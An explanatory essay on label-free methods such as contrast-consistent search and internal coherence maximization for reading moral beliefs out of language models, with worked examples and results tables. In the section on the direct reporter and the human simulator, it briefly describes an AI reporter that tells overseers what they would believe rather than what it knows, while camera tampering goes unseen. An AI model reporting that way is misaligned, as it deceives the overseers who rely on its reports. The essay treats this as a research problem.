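# Searching a language model for moral beliefs without labels, and why consistency cannot identify moral truth

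## What a search for a model's moral beliefs is meant to find

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for finding which claims a language model treats as true without supplying any right answers. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and today's chatbots run on such models. The methods search the network's internal activity, or its predictions over many claims, for a pattern that follows the logic of truth, so that when a statement comes out true, its negation comes out false. Researchers first tried these methods on matters of fact, such as whether cats are mammals. Some have since applied them to moral claims, for which there is no answer key that everyone accepts.

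*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example of a clash between care and authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A hospital that plans to let a model advise its staff might want to know whether the model believes the nurse did wrong.

The obvious way to find out what a model believes about morality is to ask it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) presents a survey method for this, with statistical measures of how likely a model is to make a given choice and how uncertain that choice is. Such a survey describes the model's answers well, but the answers may not reflect its beliefs, because training shapes them for other purposes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et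 al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors. A model trained to write what people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In the nurse's case, a chatbot may simply have learned which reply draws the fewest complaints.

The hospital could instead collect human verdicts on many cases and use them to train or check a readout, but those verdicts may be unreliable. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) say that ground-truth data for moral evaluation is hard to build because moral frameworks are plural and biases are pervasive, so they use a label-free method. For example, Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, inherited systematic biases and cultural limitations from its training data, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*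 (2025). Someone who trusts neither the model's answers nor the labels usually looks inside the model instead.

### Activations, features, probes and salience

While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The smallest model that Reblitz-Richardson studied has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers each. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space they form. A probe is a small classifier that detects a feature from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

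Suppose a layer's first activation is 9 for a text with an angry tone and 0 for a calm one, and its second is 1 for a text about a harmful act and 0 for a harmless one. Four texts, one of each combination, then have activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (9, 0) and (9, 1). A probe with weights 0 and 1 detects harm, and a probe with weights 1 and 0 detects tone. Training with labels for harm will produce the first probe. Without labels, a method that looks for the direction in which the texts differ most will find tone, even though the activations also encode harm, because a gap of 9 is much larger than a gap of 1. Tone is the more salient feature, meaning that it stands out more strongly in the activations or predictions and so is easier for an unsupervised method to find.

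Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same point with a real model in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They made up an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether their label-free method could recover it. The method failed because nothing makes that preference stand out to the model among all the other ways poems differ.

Moral features exist in the loose sense that probes can find moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. The directions the probes learned overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones), compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts.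 Further probes told moral dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy on average. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from the shape of the dilemma directions that the model represents moral tension but no ready-made judgment. The experiment supports the claim about tension but not the one about judgment, because probes trained to separate dilemmas from neutral text would miss a verdict on a dilemma even if the activations contained one.

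Showing that a component affects the model's answer also doesn't establish what the component responds to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) starts from the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and notes that a component that shifts the next word could be responding to moral content, to evaluation of any kind (including etiquette and prudence), or merely to the cue word.

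### The direct reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a standard statement of the general problem, and it predates most of this work. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence by looking at the predicted videos. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. The system must in some sense register this, or it could not predict the video correctly. So the designers add a second component, a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer.

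Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that, even when the person should believe something else. In the training scenes the two give the same answers, so they score equally well. But if the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the same pair of terms to explain the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

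In the nurse's case, a human simulator would report how people are likely to judge it, and a direct reporter would give the model's own judgment. The two would agree on easy claims, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong. They would disagree only on claims where the model's judgment differs from the prevailing one, and nobody has trustworthy labels for those claims.

Christiano and colleagues nonetheless declined to extend the problem from diamonds to morals. They confined themselves to "narrow" questions, whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening in the world, and they chose camera tampering partly because facts about it are not "philosophically fraught". They considered asking the system how good an action's consequences are "way outside the scope" of that problem. The phrase "what the person should believe" has a plain meaning when the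 question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, but people disagree about what they should believe in the nurse's case.

### Five possible targets

Distinguishing between the two reporters is therefore not enough for moral questions, because a readout that labels the nurse's act "not wrong" might reflect any of five things.

A search for a model's moral beliefs might find the moral truth, whether or not anyone accepts it, or the model's own moral beliefs, which could be mistaken. Whether models have beliefs at all is contested. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set that debate aside because something in a model's weights causes consistently successful predictions, and they wanted to find that something. This is a sensible working definition for facts about films or companies. A moral version would need a substitute for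 successful prediction, and might define a moral belief as whatever guides the model's advice and choices across many situations. A sceptic can add that a model trained only to predict human writing may have learned other people's moral views without having any of its own.

Human consensus is the third target, and there is good evidence that models capture much of it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* recounts an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated at .95 with those of human participants. Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports moral concepts that lie along highly separable directions and are arranged much as people arrange them. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested linear probes on a harder task, reconstructing a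 ten-number profile of how people categorise a case morally. The best model reached an R² of only 0.26, so the probe recovered about a quarter of the variation. The two results are compatible because a model can distinguish care from loyalty without storing, in a form that a linear probe can read, exactly how strongly people see each of them in a given story.

A search could also find the view of a persona, a character or group whose outlook the model can represent and imitate. For example, a hospital compliance officer would probably condemn the nurse, while a hospice volunteer might not. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such views, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps in predicting text from the internet. Consensus differs from a persona's view because it is an aggregate, though the distinction is less clear when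 the persona is "the average person".

Finally, the readout could track what a moral theory implies. Utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, would probably imply that the nurse did nothing wrong, whereas a theory that puts a strict duty to follow professional rules first would not. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) searched for something close to what utilitarianism implies. It used contrast pairs (one question completed in two opposite ways, such as "Is this wrong? Yes" and "Is this wrong? No") on the utilitarian part of the ETHICS benchmark, where the scenarios concern how pleasant a situation is. If such a search succeeds, it has found a representation of well-being, which utilitarians will regard as most of what matters morally and critics of utilitarianism as one consideration among several.

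### Success for a realist and for an anti-realist

Three of the five targets are ordinary matters of fact. We can learn what most people think of the nurse from a survey, what a compliance officer would think from knowledge of hospitals, and what a theory implies from reading it carefully. The model's own belief is harder to determine, but it is also a question about how a system works. The first target is different, and what finding it requires depends on a dispute in moral philosophy.

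A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. On this view, the search has fully succeeded only if the readout classifies the nurse's action as wrong when it was wrong and as not wrong otherwise. This requires that the readout match the model's belief and that the belief be correct. If only the first condition holds, the hospital gets an accurate report of a mistaken belief. A realist might also accept a readout of human consensus as evidence about moral truth, to the extent that people tend to get such cases right.

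Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths of this kind, but they disagree about what follows. For a constructivist, moral truth depends on attitudes, such as what people would endorse after full and informed reflection. Searching for moral truth then means searching for a suitably idealised consensus, although somebody still has to specify whose reflection counts. An expressivist takes "the nurse did wrong" to express disapproval, so the natural target is the model's own attitude, if it has one, or the attitudes of the people it represents. An error theorist thinks that moral claims are meant to state facts that do not exist. A labelling assigns true or false to every claim in a set, and on this view the correct one marks every statement of the form "this act is wrong" as false. That labelling is consistent, but it would not help the hospital.

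### Identifiability and the assumption about salience

Identifiability is the question of whether the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Suppose two unknown numbers add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −90 and 100, and measuring the sum again or more precisely does not narrow the choice. If we know that both are positive whole numbers, nine ordered pairs remain. If we also know that the first exceeds the second by 4, they must be 7 and 3. An assumption can also force a unique answer that is wrong. Anyone who assumes the two numbers are equal will confidently answer 5 and 5, even if they are really 7 and 3, and measuring the sum will never reveal the mistake.

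The vault reporter has this problem because the labels for easy scenes fit both the direct reporter and the human simulator. A label-free search for moral beliefs has even less data. It gives up the labels for easy cases and keeps only consistency requirements, so it needs something else to make up for them.

The founding work on facts relied on the assumption that truth is the most salient feature in a language model that passes the consistency test, so an unsupervised search will find it. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features are likely to share, and they headed one part of their results "Truth is a salient feature". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each contrast pair. It sometimes worked when fitted to a single pair. A simpler method, which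 takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, did nearly as well.

Burns and colleagues asked only questions with well-defined answers and scored their probe against answers people already agreed on. Truth and human opinion almost always coincide on such questions, so a probe that tracked either one would score well. When Farquhar and colleagues separated truth from other features, they found that label-free methods tracked whichever feature was most prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues list human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the features that can be more prominent than truth. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, statements by public figures and asked whether they were factually correct. Nearly all the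 methods they tried produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Larger models may represent factual truth more prominently, but that would not show that moral truth is prominent in them too.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic problems with political value claims, using a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They wanted confident scores on the arithmetic and intermediate scores on the value claims, which they treated as having no well-defined answer. A moral realist would dispute this. Every label-free method they tested was about as confident on the value claims as on the arithmetic.

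## Fitting a probe to opposite answers

To run CCS on moral claims, the hospital would need a list of yes-or-no questions and access to a model's activations, but it would not have to retrain the model.

### From a question to an averaged answer

A researcher writes the question "Is it wrong to read a patient's diary without asking?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair. One gives the correct answer, but nobody has to label which. The researcher then feeds each text to the model and records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), where the model has processed both the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues usually took the activations from the last layer, though the middle layers worked better for two of their six models.

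The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". This difference is large but irrelevant, so the researcher removes it by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that along one direction the word "Yes" adds 5 and the word "No" subtracts 5, while a correct answer adds 1 and an incorrect one subtracts 1. If reading the diary is wrong, the "Yes" text for that question has a value of 6 and the "No" text has a value of −6. For a second question, whose correct answer is "No", the values are 4 and −4. The "Yes" average is 5 and the "No" average is −5. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the diary question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the remaining values depend only on whether each answer is correct.

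The CCS probe adds a constant to its weighted sum of the activations and passes the total z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05. CCS treats this value as the probability that the text is true, written p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Since they rarely match exactly, CCS averages them to get ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]. Averages above 0.5 go into one group and those below 0.5 into the other.

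### The two parts of the loss

Without labels, the weights have to come from a loss, a number that is high when the outputs break certain rules. The CCS loss has two parts:

Consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

Confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". To be perfectly consistent with the 0.2, the output for "Yes" would have to be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The gap is 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The averaged answer is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

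Neither loss is enough alone. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text has a consistency loss of 0, since 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5, but it does not distinguish between the two answers. The confidence loss of 0.25 penalises this. A probe that gives 0 to every text has a confidence loss of 0, but it scores both "Yes" and "No" as false, so its consistency loss is 1. The fitting procedure adds the two losses, averages the sum over all the pairs and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average. Burns and colleagues repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

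The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so it biases the probe towards low outputs. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, calculated that a probe that gives the same output for every input has the lowest loss, 0.2, when that output is 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues removed the bias by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

### The sign problem

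If we swap the two outputs, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the losses are still 0.01 and 0.04, but the averaged answer drops from 0.85 to 0.15. Reversing the sign of a probe's weights and constant turns each output p into 1 − p, so every probe has a counterpart that gives the opposite answers. Both have the same corrected loss, so a probe that classifies every statement correctly scores no better than one that classifies every statement incorrectly. CCS therefore sorts claims into two groups without establishing which group is true.

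Burns and colleagues scored their probes under both readings and reported the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the answer key, which does little harm when the questions are about film reviews. The choice matters far more for moral claims, because the wrong one reverses every verdict. Reading the diary becomes acceptable and comforting a frightened patient becomes wrong, but the labels are as consistent as before.

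The natural remedy is an anchor case, a moral claim whose answer the researcher treats as known. But a probe that is right about 80% of claims has a one in five chance of misclassifying any given anchor, and the researcher would then reverse a good probe. Taking the majority over five anchors cuts that risk to about 6% if the errors are independent. A researcher could instead use arithmetic to fix the probe's sign and then apply the probe to ethics, but this assumes that the same direction marks correct answers in both.

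Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell which group is true by logic alone. Suppose "lying to a patient is wrong" and "comforting a patient is wrong" fall into different groups. One of them must be false, so the claim that both acts are wrong is also false, and the group containing that claim is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

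The trick requires the probe to handle compound sentences, and the evidence that probes can do this is mixed. In *CCS on compound sentences*, probes fitted to simple statements in Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, were about 76% accurate on simple statements, 75% on statements joined by "and", and 61% on statements joined by "or". Probes trained with labels reached about 97% on all three. In the older Llama 2 70B, probes fitted to simple statements did about as well on "and" and slightly better on "or", but probes fitted to conjunctions were only 62% accurate on conjunctions. A probe that classifies about three quarters of conjunctions correctly could still settle the sign if the researcher checked many of them and the errors were not systematic. Even then, the trick would only separate true from false according to whatever feature the probe tracks. That feature could be what most people believe,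 since common beliefs about lying and comforting also obey the rule for "and".

An unresolved sign can also distort conclusions about a model's values. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) fitted CCS probes to harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They distinguish a "safe-aligned" pattern, in which the probe assigns high belief to the safe statements, from an equally coherent "harm-aligned" pattern that favours the harmful ones. Reversing the probe turns one pattern into the other. Polar Consistency, one of their two metrics, measures whether the probe treats a statement and its opposite coherently, and its value stays the same when every p becomes 1 − p. Concluding from a CCS probe that a model secretly endorses harmful claims therefore requires independent grounds for the probe's sign.

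### Writing contrast pairs for moral claims

CCS assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true. "Wrong" and "not wrong" satisfy this assumption because they are contradictories, meaning that every act is one or the other and no act is both. "Wrong" and "obligatory" can violate it because they are only contraries. No act can be both, but some acts, such as drinking a cup of tea, are neither.

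A probe that correctly gave 0.05 to "drinking tea is wrong" and 0.05 to "drinking tea is obligatory" would have a consistency loss of 0.81. If it gave 0.95 to "obligatory" instead, the loss would fall to 0. Fitting a probe to such pairs therefore favours absurd answers about the many acts that are neither wrong nor obligatory. Pairing "good" with "bad" causes the same problem, because an act can be neither. "Right" can mean either permitted or required, and it is the contradictory of "wrong" only when it means permitted.

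Sadiekh and colleagues wrote pairs of both kinds. In some, the safe statement is the harmful one with "not" inserted. In others, the two statements express opposed views but are not strict negations, for example, that women are too emotional to lead and that women are effective leaders in many fields. They avoided the tea problem by adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement separately, so CCS compared each assertion only with its own denial.

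The same device helps with a problem with the word "not". A researcher who builds pairs from "this is wrong" and "this is not wrong" has to assume that the model represents truth the same way in affirmative and negative sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this for factual statements by training probes on affirmative sentences and applying them to the negated ones. The truth direction also worked on the negated sentences in more capable models, but not in weaker ones.

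The question must also specify the kind of wrongness. Skipping a safety check can be imprudent, and interrupting a surgeon can be rude, without either being immoral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence in 14 models. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the components that shifted moral answers accounted for the same share of the effect on moral and other judgments. Without the word, their share was about 10% smaller for moral judgments than for the others. A probe fitted only to moral pairs could therefore learn a general distinction between good and bad conduct. Writing "morally wrong" in every question makes the meaning clearer, and the subtraction removes the word's constant effect because it appears in both halves of every pair. But the wording does not make the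 components that produce the answer specific to morality, so the researcher should also test the probe on questions about etiquette and prudence.

Moral pairs are especially likely to differ in sentiment as well as in truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that sentiment caused this problem in COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. In one item, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a queue, and the two possible results are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA. When Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how strongly the two halves of each pair opposed each other, the top direction separated unpleasant endings from pleasant ones. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

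Most wrong acts sound unpleasant, so a probe fitted to a list of moral questions could easily detect sentiment and be mistaken for a moral probe. It helps to include acts that sound nasty but are permissible, such as amputating a gangrenous foot, and acts that sound nice but are wrong, such as charming a patient into changing a will.

Dilemmas raise a different problem, because the fitting procedure favors a firm verdict in either direction even when the model is undecided. Burns and colleagues state the consistency rule for "clear-cut" questions and leave other cases to future work. If the model is undecided about the nurse who gave the unapproved painkiller, the faithful outputs are 0.5 and 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a form of the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement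 is either true or false. Someone who thinks some moral questions have no determinate answer would reject this assumption for the cases the hospital most wants to ask about.

A more cautious procedure is to fit the probe on clear cases, then apply it to the dilemmas and report both outputs as well as their average. The average combines the first output with one minus the second, so it is 0.5 when both outputs are 0.5, which suggests indecision, and also when both are 0.9, which means that the probe marks both answers as true.

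### When most of the listed acts are wrong

Subtracting the averages works badly on lopsided lists, and lists of moral questions tend to be lopsided because people write down more misdeeds than innocent acts. Suppose that nine acts out of ten are wrong and the numbers are otherwise as in the diary example. The average of the "Yes" texts is then 5.8 rather than 5. After the subtraction, the wrong acts are at 0.2 and −0.2, while the innocent act is at −1.8 and 1.8. A little noise would be enough to get a wrong act misclassified. If all ten acts are wrong, the average is 6 and every text ends up at 0, so the probe has no difference to detect. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives this explanation of why lopsided data can make any method that uses contrast pairs in this way fail.

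Wrong acts also vary in how strongly the activations mark them as wrong. In the same example, a wrong act whose signal was 0.5 instead of 1 would end up at −0.3, on the same side as the innocent act. If clearer wrongs leave stronger signals, the probe would in effect measure whether an act is worse than the average act on the list, and a petty theft could be classed as acceptable because the other acts were murders. Error theorists hold that every statement of the form "this act is wrong" is false. CCS cannot return that labelling if all the questions have this form, because subtracting the averages removes any answer that is the same for every question.

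A researcher can make about half of the correct answers "Yes" without labels by choosing the wording at random, asking "Is this wrong?" of some acts and "Is this acceptable?" of others. This works however many of the acts are wrong, so long as the researcher averages over both wordings together. But whether a text condemns the act then becomes a new distraction. "Wrong? Yes" and "Acceptable? No" both condemn it, and this feature has opposite values in the two halves of every pair, where the subtraction would have removed it under a single wording.

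### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models from 2022 or earlier, all small by present standards, and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA), with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% for fitting and the rest for testing. They mainly compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold so that the predictions were split evenly between the two answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The labelled probe serves as a ceiling, and the principal component analysis (PCA) column shows a simpler method that uses only the direction of greatest variation.

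| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on the pairs | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Without calibration, zero-shot prompting averaged 62.8%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. T5 accounts for most of CCS's four-point gain over calibrated prompting, and RoBERTa did worse with CCS.

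In the more striking experiment, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model therefore seems to encode correct answers that it doesn't give, which is what the hospital hopes to exploit. But a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model.

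An accuracy of 50% is also too low a baseline for judging CCS. Roger found that probes with random, unfitted weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring allows reversing the answers of a probe that does worse than chance. CCS still did better than these random probes.

### How much the consistency term contributes

PCA has no loss term for consistency. It classifies each question by where the difference between the activations for its two opposite answers falls along the direction of greatest variation. Emmons (2023), cited by Farquhar and colleagues, pointed out that PCA recovers roughly 97 to 98% of the performance of CCS in the original experiments. Most of that performance therefore seemed to come from the pairs of opposite answers rather than the new loss.

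The percentage slightly overstates how well PCA did relative to CCS. Guessing scores 50%, so it is fairer to compare their margins above chance, which were 20.1 points for PCA and 21.2 for CCS. By that measure, PCA did about 95% as well. Averaging also obscures the gap on T0, where CCS led by 12 points. But the main observation still holds, and PCA, the simpler method, did better than CCS on RoBERTa.

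Farquhar and colleagues then checked how often CCS and PCA give the same answer to the same question. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. They concluded that the consistency condition "does not do much". The agreement alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two probes that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions. It is stronger evidence when combined with the two methods' similar accuracies.

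Later work on the loss supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues obtained nearly the same probe weights from a different loss. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the original loss in turn, using five datasets and Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 87 to 100% with the full loss, 81 to 100% with the confidence term alone, and 60 to 70% with the consistency term alone.

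A probe can easily satisfy the consistency term without distinguishing the two answers. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, both outputs stay near 0.5 and add up to about 1 whatever the question. The confidence term rules out such directions by favouring those with large variation, which PCA also finds.

Consistency still plays a part. PCA picks out large differences between the two halves of a pair. Schouten and Bloem, following Belrose, note that the variance of a difference grows when the halves vary a great deal and also when they move in opposite directions, so PCA implicitly favors opposition.

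The explicit term also matters in some conditions. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer, PCA's accuracy dropped to 51% on a dataset about which country a city is in, while CCS's stayed at 98%. The second strongest direction still predicted truth with 97% accuracy, but something other than truth varied more in the activations.

Fitting the consistency term also doesn't guarantee consistent answers to new questions. Roger found that on unseen questions CCS probes often marked both halves of a pair as true or both as false. Their loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Accuracy stayed high because CCS averages the first output with one minus the second, which hides these contradictions. For example, outputs of 0.95 and 0.6 mark both halves as true, but they give an average of 0.675, which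 counts as a "yes".

In a moral search, most of the logic of truth therefore comes from how the researcher writes the pairs and subtracts the averages. Minimizing the loss then picks out a prominent direction among those on which the two halves of each pair differ. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can be equally low for any yes-or-no labelling of the questions.

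## Labelling a whole set of claims by coherence

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a labelling of a whole set of claims at once. Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for tasks that people judge unreliably. It uses a model's predictions rather than its activations, so the hospital would not have to choose a layer or fit a probe. Instead, it would put labelled claims into a prompt and read the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. The method normally uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant.

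### The two parts of the score

Suppose a prompt lists 99 moral claims, each followed by "True" or "False", and then a hundredth claim with no label. If the 99 labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, it will give a high probability to the label that extends the pattern. ICM hides each label in turn, reads the probability of that label when the prompt contains all the other labelled claims, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability:

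Mutual predictability = sum over all claims of log P(this claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels)

A label that the model expects with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one that it expects with probability 0.1 contributes −2.30.

The other part of the score counts contradictions. The researcher writes a simple rule for spotting them, for example that "reading this diary is wrong" and "reading this diary is acceptable" cannot both be true. For mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct. The full score is:

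Score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

Each part has useless solutions on its own. A labelling that marks every claim as true has high mutual predictability, because after 99 "True" labels the model predicts another. With 100 acts and two opposite claims about each, a researcher could toss a coin to decide which claim in each pair to mark as true and still avoid contradictions, so 2^100 labellings pass the consistency rule. Combining the two parts excludes both kinds of solution, because the first labelling marks opposite claims as true and the coin tosses follow no pattern that the model could use.

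The penalty is weaker than it looks, though. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. A contradiction therefore lowers the score by 2 points, as much as a fall in one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.865. This helps explain why many contradictions remained when they only maximised the score, and why ICM also repairs contradictions directly.

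### The search

A hundred claims have about 10^30 possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds a labelling step by step, starting with random labels on a few claims, typically eight. The model needs some labels as context to infer the task, but starting with random labels on every claim often traps the search in a poor labelling.

At each step, ICM picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled claims. If the new label contradicts an existing one, ICM lists the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and adopts the highest-scoring one, provided it scores higher than the contradictory version. ICM then compares the result with the labelling from before the step. It always keeps the result if the score has risen, and keeps it with probability e^(−d/T) if the score has fallen by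 d. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores early on helps the search escape poor labellings.

The table follows a search over four claims, using invented probabilities and an α of 50:

1. Reading a patient's diary without asking is wrong.
2. Reading a patient's diary without asking is acceptable.
3. Gossiping about a patient's illness is wrong.
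4. Comforting a frightened patient is wrong.

| Step | Labels on claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | –, –, True, True | –, –, 0.8, 0.2 | −91.6 |
| Label claim 1 | True, –, True, True | 0.9, –, 0.9, 0.2 | −91.0 |
| Propose "True" for claim 2 | True, True, True, True | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | −138.8 |
| Possible repair | True, False, True, True | 0.95, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | −134.1 |
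| Possible repair | False, True, True, True | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | −138.2 |
| Relabel claim 4 | True, –, True, False | 0.9, –, 0.9, 0.8 | −21.7 |
| Label claim 2 | True, False, True, False | 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 | −21.6 |

The random start labels claim 4 as true, a label to which the model assigns a low probability. The label on claim 1 adds a negative term to the sum, but it also makes the label on claim 3 more predictable, so the score rises slightly and ICM keeps the label on claim 1.

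ICM is likely to pick claim 2 next, because it favours claims that the consistency rule connects to existing labels. After three "True" labels, the model predicts a fourth, which contradicts claim 1. The better way to fix the contradiction scores −134.1, which is 43 points lower than the score without claim 2. ICM has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting such a drop at this stage, so it leaves claim 2 unlabelled for now. It then returns to claim 4 and changes the label to "False", which raises the score to −21.7. The model now predicts "False" for claim 2 as well, and the search ends with a sensible labelling.

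ICM tends to add high-probability labels first. At a temperature of 10, it would accept a new label about 59% of the time if the model assigned that label a probability of 0.9, but only about 3% of the time if the model assigned it 0.5, assuming the other labels' probabilities stayed the same.

The reverse of the final labelling (False, True, False, True) is equally free of contradictions. CCS cannot choose between a labelling and its reverse, but ICM's labels are the words "True" and "False", which the model has already learned to use. Wen and colleagues tested how much this helps by starting ICM with all the labels wrong. On a set of factual questions, accuracy fell only moderately, which suggests that what the model has learned about the two words is usually enough to pick the right labelling over its reverse.

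### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues evaluated ICM on four tasks, using Llama 3.1 models from 2024 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are correct. In GSM8K, it does the same for solutions to school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless, and in the last task, which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM labelled a training set, the model learned from those labels, and the researchers measured its accuracy on new examples. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, with a last column for the same model trained on human annotators' labels for Alpaca and on the benchmark's correct labels for the other tasks.

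| Task | Asking directly | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | about 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author gender | – | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

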